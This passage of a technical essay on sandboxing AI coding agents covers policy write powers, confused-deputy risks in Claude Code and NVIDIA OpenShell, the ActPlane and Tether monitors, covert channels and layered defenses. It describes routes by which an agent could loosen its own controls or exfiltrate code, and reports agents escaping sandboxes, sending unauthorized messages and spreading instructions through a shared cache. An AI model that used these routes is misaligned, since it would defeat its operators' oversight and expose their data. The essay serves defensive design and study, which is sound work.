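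Several of OpenAI's changes were still under way in August, and their value will depend on whether they keep working as the infrastructure changes. OpenAI plans to regularly attack its research environments with its own models and to run automated probes that check whether the controls still work. These probes could also catch a Kubernetes policy that no plugin enforces, because they would attempt the forbidden connection instead of reading the configuration.

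## Who can change the policy

A proxy on a separate machine can check every connection correctly and still fail to enforce R3. Suppose it reads its list of permitted domains from a file in the developer's project folder. If the setup script adds an unfamiliar server's domain to that file, the proxy will allow requests to that server once it reloads the list. R3 is therefore advisory under the first test, because the workload can edit the policy even though it cannot modify the proxy.

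### Four powers over a policy

Someone has to write a policy, and some program has to load it. Most systems also let someone change the policy during a run or grant an exception for a single action. A workload may hold any of these powers itself, or it may get a more trusted program or person to use the power on its behalf. For a coding agent, the possibilities include these:

| Power | The workload uses it directly | A trusted program or person uses it for the workload |
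|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | It edits the settings file | The developer merges a change that includes new settings |
| Loading the policy | It restarts the harness with a different settings file | The harness loads whatever settings it finds in a folder |
| Changing the policy during a run | It edits a file that the harness rereads | The user clicks "always allow" |
| Granting an exception | It runs a command with the sandbox switched off | A reviewer approves the command |

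Blocking one way of changing the policy does not block the others. For example, a process cannot undo the kernel restrictions on itself, but the harness rereads its settings file at the start of the next session. If the workload has edited that file by then, the new session starts with weaker restrictions.

### Settings files in the project folder

Claude Code reads settings from a personal file in the developer's home folder, managed settings that an organization can supply, and optional project settings in a subfolder called `.claude`. Project settings are convenient because they are stored with the code, so everyone on a team gets the same configuration. When a developer chooses a sandbox mode from Claude Code's menu, the program saves that choice in the project settings.

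R1 does not protect these files, because it lets the workload write anywhere in the project folder, which may contain the settings that implement R2 and R3. A workload could therefore delete R2 and R3 without breaking R1. The change might take effect in the same session. According to Anthropic, when someone edits the lists of permitted folders during a session, the next sandboxed command runs under the new lists.

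NVIDIA's security guidance requires that agents be unable to change configuration files, wherever the files are, even with the user's approval. A user who wants a change has to make it by hand. One reason is that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Another is that a harmful hook in a shared repository reaches everyone who copies the repository. User approval is not enough protection, because approving one change to a settings file can amount to approving many later actions that nobody has described yet.

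Ordinary file permissions provide only weak protection here. On Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and create another with the same name. A sandbox can mount the configuration files read-only instead, but then it needs a complete list of them, including files that do not exist yet. Keeping the binding rules outside the project is simpler.

Standing instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, also need some protection, even though their instructions are only advisory for the model. Anthropic points out that the agent loads any malicious text in such a file every time it starts.

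### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Three vulnerabilities reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 depended on the mistaken assumption that nothing in the folder could take effect before the developer answered. Claude Code processed some project settings during startup. Those settings can define hooks, so a stranger who wrote the repository could supply part of the configuration and have Claude Code load it.

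Claude Code now reads or runs a project's configuration only after the developer accepts. Anthropic advises other companies to treat opening a project, loading its settings or accepting a connection from the same machine as carefully as they would a request from the internet.

The repair rightly leaves the decision to the developer, but the developer's answer to the trust prompt covers only the folder as it is at that moment. The settings may change the next time the developer downloads updates or when the workload edits them, so they still need write protection.

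### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial computer service. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the service's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

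A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its client and uses that authority on the client's input. In Hardy's case, nobody altered the compiler or bypassed the operating system. The compiler was supposed to use its own authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging file, but it had no way to tell the system which authority applied to which file. Hardy's remedy was to pass the authority along with the request. For example, a client on Linux can open the file itself and hand the open file to the compiler, so the kernel checks the client's rights.

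Research on coding agents in 2026 repeatedly found that a harness outside the sandbox can easily become a confused deputy, because it acts on the model's output and reads files that the workload can write.

Claude Code lets a developer exclude commands from the sandbox if they cannot work inside it. One example is `docker compose`, which starts a group of containers. Claude Code checks each command's text against the developer's list, but what `docker compose` does depends on a configuration file, which is often in the project folder. Anthropic warns that Claude could write that file and then run the command outside the sandbox, which would let the workload control what an approved command does.

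A background service can also act for a workload using permissions the workload lacks. Docker's service, for example, runs on the host and accepts requests through a local socket, so Anthropic warns that a sandbox with access to that socket effectively has access to the host.

The surest remedy is to run the deputy inside the workload's sandbox, where it has no extra authority to misuse. If it has to stay outside, it should take instructions only from files the workload cannot write. A deputy that must read the workload's files becomes part of the trusted computing base and has to check everything in them that could affect how it uses its authority.

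### Exceptions to a sandbox

Harmless commands sometimes fail in a sandbox. When this happens in Claude Code, the model can ask to run the command again without the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox handles the request, and the outcome in a terminal session depends mainly on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting file edits automatically | The user decides |
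| Auto mode | A classifier model reviews the command |
| "Don't ask" | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypassing permissions | The command runs without review |

If the developer has already allowed all `curl` commands to avoid prompts, the same rule approves running `curl` outside the sandbox, though the developer may have had only sandboxed commands in mind. The command then gets the developer's full access, even if it needed only one extra folder.

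A strict mode turns these retries off, although commands on the exclusion list still run outside the sandbox. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because some software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. A developer who relies on the sandbox should select the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead.

Codex can let a reviewing model decide on approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this doesn't change the main agent's limits, and there are no requests to review if the developer sets the approval policy to "never".

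In Claude Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to grant an exception to the policy. The agent loop now runs on the host, so a program outside the guest acts on the model's output. Whether that program can grant exceptions depends on its code.

### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, can make much narrower exceptions. A central gateway stores the policies, and each sandbox has a supervisor that applies the network rules. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the supervisor enforces these rules from outside the agent's workload.

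According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the rules for files and for the agent's user account are fixed when the sandbox is created, and changing them means destroying it and making another. Network rules can change while the agent is working. This division suits the mechanisms, since a process can't remove its Landlock restrictions but a proxy can load a new list at any time.

OpenShell blocks connections that are not in the policy and shows them to an operator, who can approve them. An optional feature, the policy advisor, lets the agent suggest the new rule. In NVIDIA's example, an agent wants to update a project's documentation on GitHub:

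1. The proxy refuses the request and returns an error that identifies the program, the server and the type of request.
2. The agent proposes a rule that would let GitHub's command-line tool upload files to the documentation folder of one repository.
3. The gateway stores the proposal, and a program called the policy prover checks it for certain risks.
4. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. If the developer gives a reason for a rejection, the agent receives it and can suggest something narrower.
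5. After an approval, the supervisor loads the new rule and the agent tries again.

The workload can request a policy change but cannot approve it. In NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* (May 2026), the developer approves the exact rule, and the agent's explanation is only supporting context. This helps with the third test, false inputs, because a persuasive explanation does not change what the rule permits.

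The gateway also has to distinguish the developer from the workload. NVIDIA's *Access Control*, which covers Kubernetes installations, explains that users' private keys stay out of the sandboxes and that supervisors identify themselves with separate tokens. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that putting a user's certificate in a sandbox would remove this distinction. An organization that uses an outside login service can also define administrator and user roles. If it defines neither, the gateway accepts anyone with a valid login and does not distinguish administrators from users.

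In May, only a person could approve the advisor's proposals. By June, NVIDIA had added an optional automatic mode in which the gateway approves a proposal itself if the prover finds nothing wrong. The prover asks whether the proposal would:

- reach certain special local addresses, such as the service that gives cloud machines their credentials
- let a program whose traffic the proxy can't inspect reach a server where a credential applies
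- let a program use a credential at a new server
- allow a new type of request where the program could already use a credential

All four questions are about protecting credentials. By this list, a proposal to contact an unfamiliar public server without a credential would raise no finding, and the gateway would approve it. The workload could then send the project's source code to that server. The automatic mode also applies to proposals that OpenShell itself drafts from refused connections.

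In automatic mode, the workload can therefore loosen R3 through a trusted program. That may be acceptable to a developer who only fears misuse of accounts, but not to one who wants to keep the code private. An administrator can require manual approval for every sandbox on a gateway, or impose a global policy that blocks updates to individual sandboxes.

OpenShell's rules name the programs that may use a connection, but a workload might replace one of those programs with its own. To prevent this from working, OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program when it first encounters the file, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. The proxy can also check individual requests, but by default it records violations and lets the requests through. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules. Until the operator switches to enforcement, a rule that permits only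 downloads will not stop an upload.

### Tightening without loosening

A simple rule covers all these cases: a workload may tighten its own policy but never loosen it. Write *P* for the set of actions that the current policy permits and *P*′ for the set after a change. The workload may make the change only if

*P*′ ⊆ *P*

so that the new policy permits nothing the old one forbade. Seccomp and Landlock already follow this rule.

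Whether a workload can loosen its own policy can depend on how the product combines policies from different sources. Suppose an administrator permits the set of actions *A*, the developer permits *D*, and the project's settings permit *J*. If the product permits only the actions that all three allow, *A* ∩ *D* ∩ *J*, each source can only remove actions. If it permits every action that at least one of them allows, *A* ∪ *D* ∪ *J*, the workload may be able to add actions by editing the project's settings file.

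Unless an administrator locks the lists of writable folders, Claude Code combines them, so a developer can add folders to the company's list. In an example from Anthropic, a company permits writing to its tools folder and a developer adds a personal folder, so commands can write to both. Claude Code also combines lists of forbidden folders, but this is safe because a longer list forbids more.

An administrator can prevent others from loosening the sandbox by using managed settings, which personal and project settings can't override. If managed settings turn off unsandboxed retries, Claude Code ignores any project setting that would weaken the sandbox, including the project's list of excluded commands. Even without an administrator, a project's settings can't switch off the file restrictions, and since version 2.1.285 they can't restore unsandboxed retries that the developer has turned off.

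Even managed settings can contain an agent only if the agent cannot rewrite them. On Linux, they can be stored in a system file that ordinary accounts cannot normally change, but an agent running as root could rewrite it.

OpenClaw applies the tighten-only rule between two layers. The agent's settings determine which commands the agent may request, and the machine that runs those commands can apply a stricter policy but does not have to apply a looser one.

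Tightening a policy can do harm if it affects a more trusted program, as when a seccomp filter keeps a privileged program from giving up root. A workload should therefore be allowed to tighten the policy only for its own processes. OpenShell is stricter and doesn't let the agent's processes add seccomp filters at all.

The rule is hardest to accept when a task really does need more access. Suppose the developer's agent needs a library whose installer downloads a data file from a second server. R3 forbids the connection, and the workload may not add the server. The task can still go ahead, because the rule limits only what the workload may change. The developer has at least three options:

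- download the file by hand and put it in the project folder, which leaves R3 as it was
- run the installer in another sandbox that can reach the second server but contains nothing private, then copy the result back
- add the server to R3

The first two take more effort but give the agent no new way to send data out. The third is reasonable if the developer can confirm who runs the server without relying on the agent's description. An organization can also limit the damage from a bad decision in advance. NVIDIA recommends organization-wide prohibitions that no user can override by approving a request.

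The developer also has to decide how long the extra access should last. NVIDIA's guidance calls for a fresh approval every time, because an attacker could exploit a saved one later. OpenShell instead keeps each approval until someone destroys the sandbox, but limits it to particular programs and destinations. Since users pay less attention as prompts become more frequent, a saved approval in a sandbox that lasts for only one task may be safer in practice than asking at every connection.

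### Logs the workload cannot edit

An operator who allows exceptions needs an accurate record of them. The workload may need to add entries, but it should not be able to change or delete existing ones. It is safest for the enforcing mechanism to write its own log where the workload cannot reach it.

OpenShell makes the system's log folder read-only for the agent and sends sandbox logs to the gateway. The logs show when a rule was proposed, approved or rejected, and when the sandbox loaded it. For an automatic approval, OpenShell also records where the proposal came from, what the prover found, and whether automatic mode was set for the whole gateway or one sandbox. An operator can use these records to work out why a rule took effect without human review.

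Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides activity from security software on the host. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Any log written by software inside a guest also depends on the guest's kernel, so a workload with root in the guest could falsify new entries before they reach the host. Copying the log elsewhere protects only the entries already copied.

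If a planted instruction leads an agent to send out data through a permitted service, even an unaltered log may show only a successful, authorized request. The operator can learn more if the log also includes which program made the request, which account it used and how much data it sent, as long as the proxy records these facts directly rather than relying on what the agent reports.

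## Permitted actions, faults in the boundary and the case for several layers

A boundary that the workload cannot rewrite can still fail in two ways. It may permit a harmful action because it has no information about the action's purpose. It may also contain a mistake that gives the workload more authority than anyone intended. Moving the boundary farther from the workload does not solve the first problem and often makes it worse.

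### The semantic gap

If the developer's agent deletes a file in the project folder, it makes the same system call whether the file is an obsolete test or the only copy of a week's work, and R1 permits that call. This is an example of the semantic gap, the difference between what a policy means and what an outside mechanism can observe.

A control further from the workload is harder to tamper with, but it usually has less information on which to base a decision. The harness has the user's request and the text of the command. The kernel can identify the process, the file and the operation, but it doesn't have the request. A hypervisor that supplies a virtual disk may receive only reads and writes to numbered blocks.

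CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that had permission to call a gym's booking service, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a person, a resource and a condition, and narrowing the authority each time one agent passes it to another. The booking service is a good place to check each action because it records who owns each reservation and the agent cannot rewrite the service.

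### ActPlane

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. A kernel could check 45% of them by watching programs, files and connections. Another 38% depended on what a file contained, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style.

Even the checkable rules seldom contained enough detail. "Run the tests before committing" means nothing to a kernel until someone specifies the test command. ActPlane gives that job to the agent, which has already read the project:

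1. The agent writes a short rule, for example to stop any commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code.
2. A compiler turns the rule into a table for a small program inside the kernel.
3. That program follows the agent and every process it starts, and remembers relevant events, such as a successful test run.
4. If an action breaks the rule, the program blocks it, ends the process or only sends a notice. The agent also receives the reason, such as "run the tests first".

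The kernel program can also label data. A process that reads a labeled file acquires the label and passes it to whatever it writes, so a rule can keep that data off the network even after it has been copied several times.

ActPlane lets an untrusted agent write some of its own rules, but it separates rules by when they load. A privileged process loads the first set before the agent starts. These are enforced controls, which the agent can add to but not weaken. The rules that the agent writes later are advisory, since a hostile agent could write none.

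Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 short records of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. They replayed each record and let an agent continue for a few steps. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% to 53.7% for four alternatives. Three of the alternatives worked at the level of tool calls and missed most violations inside scripts.

The fourth alternative was ActPlane's own kernel program without the explanations. It detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the full system's 77.2%. But the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when it received an explanation. The headline score therefore measures cooperation as well as enforcement. For containment, it matters more that ActPlane missed nearly a quarter of the violations, mostly because the agent that translated the rules had made them too narrow. It also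 wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 records that contained no violation.

In another test, a model wrote rules from the descriptions of 361 workplace tasks, and ActPlane loaded them before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of these tasks, or 74%, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe.

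ActPlane slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many more processes, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. These measurements leave out the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal, because no rule fired during them.

An operator still has to trust the Linux kernel, ActPlane's program inside it, and the rules loaded at the start. A rule that names a command does not cover a different program that does the same thing. When ActPlane ends a process, the operation has already happened, so only the blocking option can stop an action that does all its harm at once.

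### Tether

A system that observes what a command does relies less on the command's name. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files, traces its system calls and holds its outgoing requests in a proxy. It translates what it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits every observed action, Tether applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

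Tether also remembers earlier actions. Suppose a company lets its agent read a sensitive inventory and upload a public status report, but forbids it to upload the inventory:

1. The agent uploads the report. The report's label is "public", so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows the copy and changes the report's label to "sensitive".
3. The agent runs the first command again, and this time Tether refuses it.

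A fixed list of permitted commands and destinations would treat the two uploads alike.

System calls do not show which bytes a program moved from one file to another, so Tether treats anything a program writes as if it may contain anything the program has already read. Under Schneider's analysis, a monitor that cannot enforce a rule about information flow exactly needs a stricter substitute of this kind. The drawback is that when an agent searches every file for a word, Tether treats it as having read all the secret ones and blocks some of its later actions.

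Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They proved that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can violate any of seven conditions, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs start from the list of actions that Tether infers. If the tracing misses a file being read, the secret may still get out even though the proof is correct.

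They therefore tested the tracing separately. A program generated chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's decision with the known correct answer. They also had a model attack the system. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps the model found.

On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, auto mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

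Tether's perfect score needs qualification. The team refined its policy by running it on benchmark records, which may have fitted it to the test. Even if the attacks were a random sample, 344 successes would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 1%. The score also excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet follow. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious.

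The list of trusted components is long:

- the host's kernel
- the system-call tracer and the disposable file layer
- the network proxy
- the code that infers actions from system calls
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime

ActPlane and Tether both narrow the semantic gap by adding an interpreter to the trusted computing base, so a mistake in interpretation can also make the boundary fail.

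### The confinement problem

Some leaks use channels that nobody intended for communication. Lampson described them in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants to stop the program from passing that data to its owner. Lampson distinguishes three kinds of channel:

- **Storage**, such as a file that the owner can read later.
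- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill that the program sends for its services. Its wording or amount could carry a message.
- **Covert channels**, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is. Another program can detect this by timing its own work.

File permissions and Landlock rules deal with the first kind. The second kind includes the names and order of the packages an agent requests. The third includes timing leaks through a shared processor, which neither ActPlane nor Tether claims to stop.

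Lampson's strictest solution is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program. If it must call another program, that program must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The customer should also be able to fix in advance what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, a system could give the workload a fixed share of the processor whether or not it has work to do, but this wastes capacity.

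A covert channel also needs a receiver. A workload alone on a server has no neighboring program to time its activity, but one on a shared server or a busy laptop may have several.

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of source code would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Slowing a channel therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys, which are safer kept outside the workload's environment.

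### Why the size of the boundary matters

Anderson's panel wanted a small monitor so that people could examine it completely. The 2026 virtual machine test illustrated the risk of exposing devices that an agent does not need.

Formal proof gives much stronger assurance than examination, but so far only for small systems. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C does exactly what its specification describes. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including the tools. It exposed 144 defects that earlier testing and use had not. At the same ratio, a proof of Linux's 40 million lines would need more than 900 million lines.

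If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. Later proofs showed that seL4 also keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers have proved that the compiled code matches the C code.

These results assume that the hardware behaves as described, that the startup code and some low-level instructions are correct, and that someone has configured the permissions properly. The proofs do not cover timing channels.

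seL4 does not replace Linux for a coding agent. File systems, drivers and network software run above it as ordinary programs, outside the proof. An agent could run in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, with another program supplying the virtual devices. If each virtual machine had its own such program, a flaw in one would not give the workload control of seL4, provided the program itself had few permissions.

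A small boundary can still have flaws. Anthropic found flaws in its own newer, smaller additions but not in gVisor, seccomp or its hypervisors, and it recommends established components, which attackers have tested for years. But QEMU has had flaws despite being old and widely used, so years of such testing are not enough when the workload can reach a large amount of code.

### Testing the boundary from inside

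Many containment failures require no flaw in the code. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models, it found that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken through the company's sandbox software.

An operator can find many such mistakes by running a test program in place of the agent. The program tries actions that the rules forbid but that would do no harm if they succeeded. Each forbidden action needs a permitted partner:

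| Rule | Harmless forbidden action | Permitted partner |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Create an empty file beside the project folder | Create an empty file inside it |
| R2 | Read a decoy in the credentials folder | Read an ordinary project file |
| R3 | Contact a server that the developer owns | Download a small package from the registry |

Pairing the forbidden request in the R3 test with a download that should succeed guards against a false pass. If the laptop has lost its network connection, both will fail, and the developer will know that the test proved nothing.

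The test program must start the way the agent's commands do, with the same account and settings. It should try each route separately, including the shell, the file-editing tool, any MCP servers and a process left running in the background. The developer should check the results from outside the sandbox, because the server's log is better evidence that no request arrived than an error message inside the sandbox.

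Repeating the tests after every change is important because an update can weaken a boundary without producing an error. For example, a harness that can no longer start its sandbox might run commands without one.

Passing an escape test shows only that the attempted routes were closed. Before outside evaluators test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic therefore asks them to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. Evaluators also confirm that the real task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

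### The arithmetic of layers

Since any boundary may have an undiscovered fault, an operator can add a second one. Suppose each of two layers fails in 1% of the cases where it should stop something. If their failures are independent, both fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause. That cause defeats both layers in 0.5% of cases. Each layer also fails for its own reasons in 0.5% of cases, and those failures coincide in only 0.0025%. The joint rate is about 0.5%, which is 50 times the independent figure. A third layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate.

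More generally, if each layer fails at rate *p* and a share *s* of its failures comes from the shared cause, the joint rate is approximately

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

With *p* at 1% and only one failure in ten from the shared cause, the result is about 0.11%, still 11 times the independent figure. Finding and removing a shared cause can help far more than adding another layer. Three kinds deserve a search:

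- **Kernels.** Landlock, seccomp and a container's namespaces look like three layers, but one serious kernel flaw could defeat them all.
- **Credentials.** A cloud firewall and a cluster's network policy are separate mechanisms. If the workload obtains a single key that can edit both, they fail together.
- **Services.** Two sandboxes that use the same package cache have a connection. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, discusses agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in such a cache. The design had assumed that a package cache would carry only packages.

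A good second layer fails for different reasons than the first. In the Tether study, auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts, but Tether could trace them. Tether cannot detect whether a permitted edit is malicious, but a reviewing model sometimes can. Using both should therefore help more than using two reviewing models that read the same text.

Layers can also interfere with each other. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, the researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got past auto mode in about 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had let the program start, blocked the command.

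The arithmetic treats failures as chance events, but an attacker or a persistent agent deliberately looks for the shared cause. An ordinary test therefore probably underestimates the joint failure rate.

### What isolation hides from security tools

Isolation can weaken monitoring, another layer of defense. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on their computers. It watches programs and files for signs of an attack and can alert staff or stop a process. On a computer running Claude Cowork, this software can observe only a single hypervisor process, not the programs inside the virtual machine.

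Anthropic advises other developers to raise the issue with customers early, because some must show regulators or auditors that they monitor every machine. A company could install the security software inside the guest, where it can observe individual programs, but a workload with root could disable it or feed it false information. Monitoring from outside is harder to tamper with, but the host may record a connection without knowing which program in the guest made it, a problem known as the semantic gap.

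Logging connections both at the host's proxy and inside the guest is better than choosing one. If the proxy records a connection that is missing from the guest's log, somebody should investigate, even if the connection was permitted.

### The dispute over sandboxing

The incidents of 2026 divided specialists over whether sandboxing is enough for capable agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two camps. Most cybersecurity practitioners blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the models' aims differed from what their developers wanted. These researchers expect such incidents to become more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

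In a comment that Willison quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek takes the first view. He argues that a freely available model from 2025, with a suitable harness, could have managed a similar escape. On this view, OpenAI's incident surprised only people who assumed that its sandboxes were sound.

Green, a cryptographer, reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent's unauthorized messages in late May, but that the company did not act until early July. Green adds that the company then rebuilt the affected server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

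Green also raises a problem that better sandboxes would not fully solve. The instructions in the shared package cache changed the behavior of the agents that read them. In Green's view, this provides both parts of a self-spreading program, or worm: a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Personal assistants could exchange such messages through email or shared documents, which their sandboxes have to permit.

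Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they do not consider controlling AI agents a solved problem. They expect further spending on control to achieve more than the same amount spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

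The laboratories do not present sandboxing as sufficient either. Anthropic advises containing the agent through its environment first and then influencing the model's behavior. After its own incidents, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also points out that containment does not address why a model took a dangerous action. OpenAI is tightening its sandboxes and networks while measuring how readily its models attack systems outside their tasks.

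*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that Anthropic tests models' behavior as well as the barriers around them because sandboxes sometimes have weaknesses their designers did not anticipate. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, though once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. The scenarios are meant to be tempting, so these rates do not predict how often models reach outside in ordinary use.

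Some of the disagreement comes from treating different sandboxes as if they were the same. Schneier introduced the virtual machine test with the words "It won't work", but it tested only an off-the-shelf machine, not a smaller boundary such as Firecracker.

It is unclear whether agents will learn to find flaws faster than defenders can remove them. Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic already has unreleased models attack its virtual machine software to find weaknesses it can repair. This should help most with code that is small enough to repair thoroughly. It will not help when an agent misuses a permission it needs for its work.
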